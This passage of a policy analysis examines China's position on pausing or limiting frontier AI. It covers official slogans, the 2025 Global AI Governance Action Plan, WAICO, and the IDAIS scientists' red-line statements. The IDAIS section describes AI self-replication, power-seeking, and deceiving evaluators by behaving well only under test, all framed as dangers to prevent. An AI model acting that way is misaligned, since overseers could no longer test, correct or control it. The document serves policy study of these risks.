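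But China is much less backward than it was. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, places China in the "first tier of global AI development". It describes a critical window rather than concluding that China can now slow down. A few weeks later, Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, repeated in the same journal Xi's line that faster AI development is a strategic question for the country. China was urged to develop quickly because it was behind, and is now urged to do so because it has nearly caught up, so the argument for speed can't really depend on backwardness.

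China would fall behind if it alone stopped developing frontier AI, but if everyone stopped, the gap would stay roughly the same. A fixed cap on capability would suit the second-place country better than a freeze, because it could keep training until it reached the cap. American companies have more chips, though, so they could still run more copies of the models the cap allowed.

The second step is partly right. Regulators who want to test a powerful model need people who understand such models, and a country without its own developers would have to rely on what foreign companies chose to tell it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu explained Beijing's recent shift on safety by saying that Chinese models had caught up, which supports the point.

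Still, findings from Concordia AI's risk-monitoring project suggest that greater capability does not by itself bring greater control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Research on controlling AI does not have to wait for bigger models. Concordia AI's 2024 survey counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from an average of six in the preceding seven months. Much of the work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, used models smaller than the frontier ones. A pause on the largest training runs would not affect most of that work. Some dangers may appear only in larger systems, and researchers could not study those directly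 during a pause, so the argument for continued development still has some force.

The third step is weakest when the danger comes from the advanced systems themselves. If a sufficiently capable AI might escape human control, the next model adds to the danger, whoever builds it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences takes roughly this view in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that ran under the words "better slow than sorry". Concordia AI's survey also cites an engineer in a Central Military Commission body who wrote that loss of control could be an existential risk for humanity.

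A Chinese official considering a pause would have to weigh three risks: that China's own models go wrong, that foreign models go wrong, and that a rival with better AI bullies China. A pause by China alone would reduce the first risk, do little about the second and make the third worse. The total risk could quite possibly rise, so the doctrine gives a respectable reason to refuse. A pause that the United States also observed, and that each side could verify, would reduce the first two risks and leave the third roughly unchanged. The conclusion that a halt raises risk therefore holds only if others keep going, a condition the slogan omits.

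The meaning of "development" also shifts, because Deng meant economic growth, while in an argument about a pause the word means training more capable models than anyone has now. China could stop training such models and still put existing ones into factories, hospitals and weather forecasting, which is most of what "AI+" is about. This seems the most damaging objection to using the phrase against a narrow limit. A defender could reply that today's frontier models become tomorrow's cheap applications, so a long halt would eventually slow growth as well. That is probably true, but it bears on how long a pause should last.

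### The April 2025 Politburo session

About a year after Yin's essay, Xi described the relation between AI and risk rather differently at a Politburo study session on AI, held on 25 April 2025 and its first on the subject since 2018. At these sessions an expert lectures the country's top officials, the general secretary speaks, and the public later gets a readout. The sessions show what the leadership considers important, so this one carries far more weight than a minister's magazine article.

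Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had never before used the second phrase about AI. The official English uses "unprecedented" twice, but the Chinese uses two different words. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece for the *Global Times*, Zhang Xin quotes the original, which calls the opportunities 前所未有 ("never had before") and the risks 前所未遇 ("never met before"). The difference may be mostly stylistic, but "never met before" suits a danger that officials have no experience of handling.

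On this account, the risks come with the technology, so more development brings more risk. This is in tension with the idea that development is the greatest security. Xi wanted officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines, and to build the early-warning and emergency-response systems that he later presented in Shanghai. Early warning at least presupposes that officials might learn something that changes their plans.

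Most of the session, though, was about promoting AI development. Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, better computing infrastructure and use of China's abundant data. He promised tax incentives, government procurement, financing and help with training talent. Four days later he visited a Shanghai centre for start-ups working on large models.

There are also reasons to doubt that he had frontier AI in mind. The readout contains no specific reference to generative AI or to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most tasks. Zheng Nanning gave the lecture this time instead of Gao Wen. Zheng is an expert in computer vision and computing architecture who had rarely discussed large models in public, and Concordia AI reads his selection as a sign of a broader focus than frontier models. Zhang Xin lists loss of control among the risks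 of AI, but alongside algorithmic bias, deepfakes and job losses, and he then blames Western technology blockades for making matters worse.

### A veto or a slogan

One can read "development is the greatest security" as ruling out any pause, and some official texts support that reading. The *People's Daily* sentence about a halt is the plainest. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" in its first principle and then tells readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", which suggests that the two are not quite equal. In November 2025 Wu Dong, the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, called AI "an irreversible trend of our time" at a forum on frontier models and said that China would keep prioritising AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030 (China Daily, 2025). If the Cyberspace Administration, which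 regulates chatbots, shares his view, it is unlikely to propose a halt.

The phrase can also be read as a slogan that officials can combine with targeted limits. Foreign minister Wang Yi used the brake image in March 2024, ten months before Ding, and his version was stricter. He said the driver should check the brakes before setting off, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*. Xu Yao, who directs a centre on AI governance, writes that risks "could spiral out of control" if innovation runs ahead of governance. He wants developers to consider security from the earliest stages of research, regulators to supervise deployment according to risk, and someone to monitor systems once they are running. Xu doesn't speak for the state, but his article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a state magazine.

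Chinese regulation is more consistent with reading the principle as a slogan. After complaints from industry, regulators relaxed the strict first draft of their 2023 rules on generative AI, yet Concordia AI judges that the final version still imposed compliance costs on companies that few other countries impose. An analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes security and development as both reinforcing and competing with each other, and the 2023 rules fit that description. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law to promise both support for AI research and better oversight of AI risks, but the new article creates no binding obligations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

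The phrase has not stopped Beijing from restricting particular products, and it would probably not stop a ban on particular behaviours. It weighs heavily against a general pause that only China observed. It does not determine whether China would accept a reciprocal limit, but it makes refusal easier, because officials who oppose the limit can quote the phrase, while those who support it have to explain why development would make China less secure in this case.

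Lu Chuanying, who teaches international relations at Tongji University, argued in February 2025 that China should treat existential risks from AI as part of its national security agenda, according to Concordia AI. His essay appeared in *People's Tribune*, a journal under the *People's Daily*. In April he told staff at the technology company Alibaba that existential risk mattered more than AI's dangers to national and military security, and that China and the United States could still work together on safety. If the party adopted his view, holding back a dangerous model would count as protecting national security, and Beijing could accept a limit without dropping the phrase "development is the greatest security." For now this is one professor's argument, and it carries much less authority than a minister's essay.

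## What the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan says about risk and restraint

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025 sets no limit on frontier AI in any of its 13 points. It includes some of the parts that a limit would need, such as common tests and a channel for warnings, but more of its measures would speed AI up.

### Who issued the plan

The English text posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance as the plan's publisher. The plan uses "we" without identifying its drafters. Fudan University calls it one of the conference's major outcome documents and says more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions took part, but attending a conference does not commit a government to the plan. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025) credits the plan to China and unnamed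 "global partners".

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, sent the plan to the Secretary-General four days later and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document, which it did. His letter, cited here in its Spanish edition, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), presented the plan as a follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Circulation puts a text on file without a vote, so the plan has less standing at the UN than the resolution that the Assembly adopted in July 2024.

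The plan has no binding force. No government signed it, and it contains no deadline, penalty or duty to report. It is still fair to treat it as Chinese policy, because China (2025) submitted it to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025, alongside Xi's 2023 initiative. The plan was submitted in Chinese and English, and Fu's letter lists both as original languages, so neither version is officially a translation of the other. The two versions differ in several places, and some of the differences bear on restraint.

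### One safety point out of 13

The preamble refers to unprecedented opportunities and risks in the same pair of Chinese phrases that Xi used with the Politburo three months earlier. The plan then lists six principles, including "ensuring safety and controllability" (安全可控). Liu, a researcher at Fudan, considers a different principle central, "aligning with development goals", and welcomes it as a move from technology-centred to development-centred governance.

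The plan's layout supports Liu's reading. Only one of its 13 points, point 10, has safety as its subject. Points 1 to 4, on opportunities, innovation, the use of AI in industry and digital infrastructure, do not mention safety, and neither does point 7, on energy and the environment. The other seven points cover open source, data, standards, public services, the UN, help for developing countries and cooperation among companies and researchers, and each has a phrase or a sentence on safety or security.

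### Point 10, clause by clause

The English version of Point 10 begins by calling for "timely" risk assessment and targeted measures to establish a "widely recognized" framework for safety governance. The Chinese version describes a framework with broad consensus (广泛共识), which is a little more demanding, since people can recognise a framework without agreeing to it. The Action Plan does not specify who assesses the risks, or whether an assessment could delay a model.

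The next clause concerns "categorized and tiered management" (分类分级管理), the stricter handling of riskier systems that Xi's 2023 initiative also proposed. This comes closest to a threshold, because someone has to decide where each tier begins. The top tier can also ban some practices outright, as it does in the European Union's AI Act. But the plan only proposes to "explore" tiers and describes none. Liu likes the clause because it replaces "one-size-fits-all" regulation, a reading that favours flexibility over a general cap.

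The Global AI Governance Action Plan is firmer about testing than about tiers. It calls for building (建立) a system to test and evaluate AI risk, but only for exploring tiers. On the scale of restraint, this counts as risk testing. Point 10 doesn't specify whether the tests would come before or after release, or what would happen to a model that failed, and both would matter a good deal.

The clause on threats and emergencies is stronger in Chinese than in English. The English version calls for governments to "promote the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response". The Chinese version calls for pressing ahead with building mechanisms (机制) for sharing threat information and handling emergencies. A mechanism is a standing arrangement, with people to contact and steps to follow, whereas governments can promote sharing without setting anything up. If one country's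 laboratory found that a model could evade its operators, others could learn of it through such a channel. Neither version makes clear whether the channel would run between states or only between agencies within each state.

The next two clauses cover personal information and the security of data during collection and "model generation", and another covers research funding, secure development standards and making AI easier to interpret. The point then turns to traceability, meaning records that let someone work out where an AI output or action came from. The Action Plan again proposes only to "explore" this, applies it to AI services, and gives its purpose as preventing "misuse and abuse". Traceability is therefore a safeguard against people who use AI badly, and would do little about a system that went wrong during training, before anyone offered it as a service. The point ends with open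 platforms for sharing best practices.

The English version of point 10 sounds more like a set of duties than the Chinese does because it uses "We need to" six times. The Chinese has no such phrase and is written as a series of verbs with no subject, as is common in Chinese policy documents.

*Anquan* occurs seven times in point 10, and the English translates it as "safety" four times and as "security" or "secure" three times. Point 8 calls for faster work on technical standards for *anquan*, industry and ethics, and the English there uses "security". A reader of the English could conclude that the standards in point 8 and the tests in point 10 deal with separate problems, but the Chinese uses the same word for both.

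### Safety clauses in the other points

Point 8 sends the work on standards to the International Telecommunication Union and the two main international standards bodies, the ISO and the IEC. Companies from rival countries already work together there, so an agreed test for dangerous capabilities could plausibly start in these organisations. But the plan also emphasises the role of industry and calls for balancing technological progress with risk prevention and ethics. Companies that sell AI are unlikely to write a standard that stops them from building it.

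Under point 9, public bodies should lead in using AI in health care, education and transport, and should regularly assess the safety of the systems they use. This is the only recurring test in the plan. Governments would carry it out as customers, on systems already in use, and it would affect developers only through lost sales.

Point 11 supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and calls for them to start work early. The English text gives the panel's full name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, while the Chinese omits "independent" (独立), perhaps only as shorthand. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Xu Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on developments since the plan, records that the panel has 40 members and that the first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with a fuller report and a meeting in New York due the following year.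 The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is for discussion, so neither can tell a developer to stop. They are still the best result for anyone hoping for limits, because scientists from many countries now have an official way to tell governments when a capability has become dangerous.

Point 12 includes mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which one country would accept the results of another's tests. A reciprocal limit would need something similar, since neither side could rely on the other's promise without trusting how it measures. But the plan lists mutual recognition among the things leading AI countries could do for developing ones, between joint laboratories and training courses. Liu likewise treats it as part of a chain of "research cooperation, standards recognition and talent cultivation". The most direct use of mutual recognition would be commercial, since a Chinese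 model that had passed tests at home could enter a partner's market without repeating them.

Recognition also means accepting a certificate without inspecting the evidence behind it. China's required chatbot tests focus on content, so an American regulator could learn little from a certificate based on them about whether a model might escape control. The clause would have to cover much more specific tests before it could support a limit on frontier AI.

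### What the plan leaves out

The Chinese text contains none of the usual terms for stronger kinds of restraint: loss of control (失控), red line (红线), pause (暂停), threshold (阈值) or verification (核查). The English version uses "thresholds" once, in point 5, in a call to lower them. The Chinese word there is 门槛, meaning a barrier to entry, and the sentence is about making AI easier to develop and use. Point 4 calls for building computing power faster, and computing power is the quantity a cap would most likely limit.

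The Global AI Governance Action Plan has no clause that depends on what another country does, such as an offer to hold something back if others do the same or a right to resume if others cheat. It also doesn't mention military AI, weapons or terrorism, although Xi's 2023 initiative covers military AI and terrorists.

Comparing the plan with the three documents China submitted alongside it shows that the language on risk did not simply become stricter over time.

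| | Xi's initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Action plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision" when AI is used against AI risks | None | None |
| Assessing risk | "Conduct risk assessments" | Each country sets up its own testing system | "Joint risk assessment on AI R&D and applications" | "Timely risk assessment" |
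| Emergencies | "Rapid and effective response" | None | None | Mechanisms for threat information and emergencies |
| Accepting others' tests | None | Sharing of testing and certification practices | Interoperable frameworks under the UN | Platforms for mutual recognition |

The 2025 plan is more practical than its predecessors about emergencies and about recognising tests. It is weaker on human control, which it mentions only as the general quality of "controllability". It also calls for "timely" risk assessment of AI in general, whereas the 2024 wording was "joint" assessment that explicitly covered research and development. In a joint assessment, scientists from different countries would have examined the same risks together, while each country can make a timely assessment by itself.

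Xi referred to human control again in Shanghai a year later, so the phrase's absence from the plan does not mean the leadership had dropped the idea. But the omission shows that leaders can keep repeating a principle in speeches without making it a commitment in the document that is supposed to carry it out.

The drafters must also have known about the idea of a threshold. According to Xu Yao and colleagues, several experts at the same 2025 conference argued publicly that risk would grow much faster once models crossed certain capability thresholds, and they wanted safety measures at the research stage instead of repairs afterwards. Either the drafters disagreed, or they judged that a document meant to attract developing countries was the wrong place for the idea.

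### What a reciprocal limit could use

A limit binding both China and the United States would need a shared way to measure models, a reason for each side to believe the other's results, a channel for warnings and an agreed consequence. The plan offers something for the first three. The standards work and testing system in points 8 and 10 could produce the measurements, mutual recognition could make the results acceptable abroad, and the mechanisms for sharing threat information could carry warnings. The "unified computing power standard system" in point 4 seems meant to make equipment work together, but it could also help because a cap on computing power needs a common unit.

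The plan specifies no consequence and gives outsiders no way to check compliance. States find consequences and outside checks the hardest parts to accept. Governments often agree to share information and compare methods long before they agree to inspections, if they ever do. An American negotiator could reasonably cite points 10 and 12 to Beijing as a starting point, but not as evidence that Beijing has accepted a limit.

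Xu Yao and his colleagues go further than the plan they were reviewing. They want governments to lower their hopes of a complete global system and seek "reciprocal negative constraints" (互惠的负向约束), meaning mutual promises not to do certain things, starting with disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. They also want red lines against the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems, misjudgement by autonomous weapons and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. They would back these with ways to trace violations and assign responsibility.

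The Fudan report also makes a good argument against acting too early. It argues that because nobody agrees on what would count as artificial general intelligence, governments can't tell when to adjust the speed of development. If they wait, they may miss the moment for precautions, and if they tighten rules too soon, they may suppress useful technology for nothing. This problem is serious for a limit tied to a vague label like general intelligence, but less so for one tied to a measurable ability, such as a system copying itself to another computer without permission, because testers can check for that whatever the system is called.

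### What pushes the other way

Much of the plan would make a limit on frontier AI harder to keep. Under point 1, governments and companies should explore "cutting-edge innovations" together, and under point 2 they should encourage "bold experimentation". Point 4 calls for building data centres and computing capacity faster. These can serve modest applications, but they can also train larger models, and a country that has paid for them will want to use them.

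The plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documents. Open release makes restraint harder, because a rule against releasing dangerous models can't do much about one that people have already downloaded. Point 5 asks open-source communities to follow technical safety guidelines. It also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, implying that some technology should not flow freely. The plan doesn't define "sensitive", so each government could draw that line for itself. A joint definition that covered the most dangerous models would limit their release.

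The call in point 2 to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is a polite complaint about American export controls. But the language is milder than that of Xi's 2023 initiative. The plan does not mention exclusive groups or unilateral coercive measures, perhaps because its drafters wanted as many countries as possible to feel included. That leaves slightly more room for a bargain in which China accepts some controls in return for the removal of others.

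### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The 13 points don't mention WAICO, the body that Li Qiang proposed at the same conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Guidelines aren't law, but the body could eventually write stricter ones.

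Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization for China on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

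The ministry describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance and to ensure the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The ministry's summary mentions no power to inspect laboratories, set thresholds or stop anyone. "Orderly" could one day cover restraint, but it could just as well mean development without trade disputes.

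Xi announced on 17 July that the organisation was established, but setting it up took longer. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that eight more countries joined soon after the signing and that the leadership and governance were still unsettled. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, reported that by November there were 38 founding members and the Standing Committee of China's legislature had ratified the agreement. Guo said that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South. He seems to have described training and projects as its first task, whereas Ma had described guidelines.

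WAICO's position outside the UN is in tension with point 11 of the plan, which calls the UN "the main channel". Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system and as evidence of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Guterres was more favourable, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees the signing as part of a contest between China and the United States that reminds him of the Cold War, in which one prize is the role of the world's "norms-setter" for AI.

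WAICO has so far added no restraint on frontier AI. Its members are mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few from Europe, and among the founders named in these reports only China trains models near the frontier. A WAICO limit would bind China but no other leading developer, so Beijing has little reason to accept one.

WAICO's 37 founding members besides China could together press both powers to accept limits, since countries that don't build frontier models would still suffer if one went badly wrong. But they would first have to want this more than the training, computing access and applications that China is offering them, which seems unlikely for now.

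### The plans of July 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development on the day Xi announced WAICO. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan doesn't name WAICO. Unlike the 2025 plan, it comes from named government departments, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible for results.

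Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives: data, access to computing power, open-source sharing, wider applications, training, rules and standards, cooperation on safety governance, and AI for the common good. One of the eight is about safety, not very different from one in 13 in the 2025 plan. The translation of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, again varies. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), another report on the same plan, calls the safety governance initiative "AI security and governance".

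The published summaries give far more detail about spreading AI than about controlling it. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that countries should jointly build open-source communities that are open, inclusive, secure and well governed. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds industrial cooperation platforms and the "standardized application and innovative development" of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Standards for agents could matter for safety, since worries about losing control usually concern agents. None of these summaries mentions a threshold, a halt or a promise that depends on other countries.

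The industry ministry helped to produce a separate plan on AI ethics the same day. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), it calls for "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control" throughout an AI system's life, and for companies along the supply chain to clarify their rights and responsibilities. That goes slightly further than the 2025 plan, which proposed only exploring tiers. But under the ethics plan countries are to act "in light of their national conditions", so two governments could both follow it and still put the same model in different tiers.

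## Red-line statements signed at unofficial dialogues

Chinese scientists had endorsed red lines, halting thresholds and verification before the 2025 action plan left them out. They did so in joint statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has met five times since October 2023. The participants have gone much further than any Chinese leader, calling for mandatory shutdowns, government approval during training, and limits that countries can verify in one another. But the talks are unofficial (Track 2), and the participants signed as individuals.

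### Who convenes, who pays and who signs

Professors Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, runs the series. The forum grew out of FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

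The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, rules out funding from corporate AI laboratories but names no donors. Chinese institutions have co-hosted the dialogues. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists the Beijing Academy of AI as co-host in 2024. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in 2025.

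The share of signatories who worked in China rose from four of 19 at Ditchley to 13 of about two dozen in Beijing five months later, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, the founder of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Neither company had a signatory in Shanghai in 2025, but a co-founder of Stepfun, another Chinese developer, signed.

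Some signatories have access to officials. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, and Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Among the Chinese signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, come closest to being serving officials, because they work for the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Nobody signed for a Chinese ministry, although officials could sign, as Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's technology regulator, did in Venice.

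Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in their "individual capacities".

The organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who dismiss the subject are unlikely to attend. The lists of signatories are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, but better evidence that some well-connected Chinese experts take extreme risks seriously.

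### Ditchley, October 2023: approval during training

The first statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to monitor large data centres, make frontier developers submit to independent audits, and require registration of any model above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

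Their strongest proposal concerned red lines, which they didn't yet define. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line.

The Chinese version of that last demand is stricter. The English text, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, says developers "should" demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". In the Chinese, developers must (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which amounts to a licence. A developer that could not get one partway through training would have to stop, so the demand is a conditional pause, although the signatories never used the word "pause". In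 the press release, Russell said more bluntly that developers who cannot show safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The second dialogue supplied the missing definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five short red lines, and their wording largely determines what they would forbid a developer to do.

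**Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". A developer could still use AI to write training code, but could not let an agent start a training run or copy itself to another machine unless a person agreed and took part. Chan (2026) writes in the opinion article *China is scared of AI* that American and Chinese companies are both working on recursive self-improvement, so this red line would affect current work in both countries.

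**Power-seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A developer would have to withdraw or retrain a system that collected more money, passwords or computing power than its task needed. "Unduly" is open to interpretation, since some systems, such as trading programs, are designed to make money.

Under the red line on weapons of mass destruction, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design such weapons, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. To comply, a developer would have to compare what people can do with and without the model, and withhold it if the difference was large.

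**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The line limits what a system can do, so training a capable model to refuse such requests might not satisfy it.

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other four lines. This doesn't cover lying in general. A developer could not keep a model that behaved well only when it detected a test. Without this rule, tests for the other lines would be of little use.

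The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception all prohibit an ability. Read strictly, they restrict what a company may train as well as what it may sell, and the signatories wanted to keep "developed or deployed systems" from crossing them. A laboratory that expected its next model to gain a forbidden ability would have to stop until it knew how to prevent that. On a looser reading, it could build the model and keep it contained. The statement gives no test or failing score to settle this, but it puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

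The signatories called on governments to "immediately" start registering models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that governments could see the most advanced AI inside their borders and stem the spread of dangerous models. The signatories also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard, as determined by an international audit.

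The market clause is a reciprocal limit with a penalty. A country that let its companies cross the red lines would lose customers abroad. This addresses the worry that a country that restrains its companies will fall behind. The clause would be awkward for Beijing because Chinese leaders object to technology barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". An international audit would not be unilateral, but a country that failed one would probably call the result a sanction.

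On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of support, because it is one side's account of a private meeting and hosts tend to be polite to eminent guests such as Turing Award winners. It does show that officials heard the proposal within days of its drafting.

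### Venice, September 2024: a halt before the line

A developer may discover only afterwards that it has crossed a red line. The third dialogue addressed this by adding early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be approaching a line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.

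IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains the clearest conditional pause on training in any of the dialogues. The signatories wrote that for models past the warning level, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". This specifies the trigger, who decides and which activities stop. But the signatories wrote that states "could" require this approval, while in the same passage they wrote that states "should" mandate regular testing. They seem to have been less sure of the pause than of the tests.

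The Venice signatories also wrote more about how states could trust each other. They proposed that domestic safety authorities would meet under an international body and commit to registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires". Over time, the body could use market access to enforce the rules. Researchers would develop ways to check another state's safety claims and declarations of large training runs without exposing secrets, using audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the long run, the signatories wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

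Twelve signatories from Chinese institutions, including Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, agreed to this. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept checks on chips, because it would have to let foreign devices or foreign personnel confirm what happens in Chinese data centres. Better technology would also leave some political questions open. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua's security centre, Dong supports independent checks that protect trade secrets but considers it naive to expect verification to remove all the politics. Dong regards where to draw red lines as one of the political questions.

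### Shanghai, July 2025: verifiable red lines

Earlier statements placed the danger mainly in the future, but at the fourth dialogue the signatories wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as more urgent than before, while noting that much of the rest of the statement repeats earlier ones. Concordia's head signed the statement, so the newsletter's assessment is not neutral.

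The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts to break the system before release, and monitoring before and after release. They called for global, verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards at the end. Compared with the Venice statement, the organisers' summary has less about stopping development and more about proving safety, and it does not mention expert approval before further training.

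The meeting ended on 25 July. The next day, in the same city, the WAIC organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which left out red lines. Its drafters had probably finished the text well before the scientists signed their statement, so the omission was not quite a rejection. But the red-line proposal was already 16 months old, and senior officials had heard it in Beijing.

That week, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety". Concordia found that the official readout didn't specify which risks they had discussed.

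### London, April 2026: delayed release under a legal compact

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026 and dealt with attackers who use AI. The signatories expected that groups with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They said leading AI jurisdictions, particularly the United States and China, had a special responsibility for coordination.

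To address cyberattacks, they proposed that governments and developers together set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay could be temporary and would give time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses. This proposal is firmer than the Venice statement, which used the word "could", but it covers less because it would delay release while letting training continue.

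The signatories considered a delay especially important for open-weight models, the downloadable kind that many Chinese developers publish. Such a rule would therefore burden Chinese companies considerably, which makes Yao's and Zhang Ya-Qin's endorsements notable.

The phrase "red line" does not appear in the London text, which matters because the signatories described abilities close to two of the Beijing lines. They wrote that frontier systems can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that controlled studies had found the systems give substantial help with virology protocols beyond what the internet alone provides. Whether this crosses the 2024 lines is arguable, since helping with a protocol isn't designing a weapon. Still, a developer could fairly ask what a red line is for if the people who drew it respond to a near-crossing by proposing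 a different kind of rule. A sympathetic answer is that a threshold with a delay attached is easier to apply.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries an official Chinese translation of the statement beside the English original, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signing in English. The Chinese and English versions of the statement agree closely on the legal compact and the thresholds but differ on the scale of the danger. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is probably a translation error.

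### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

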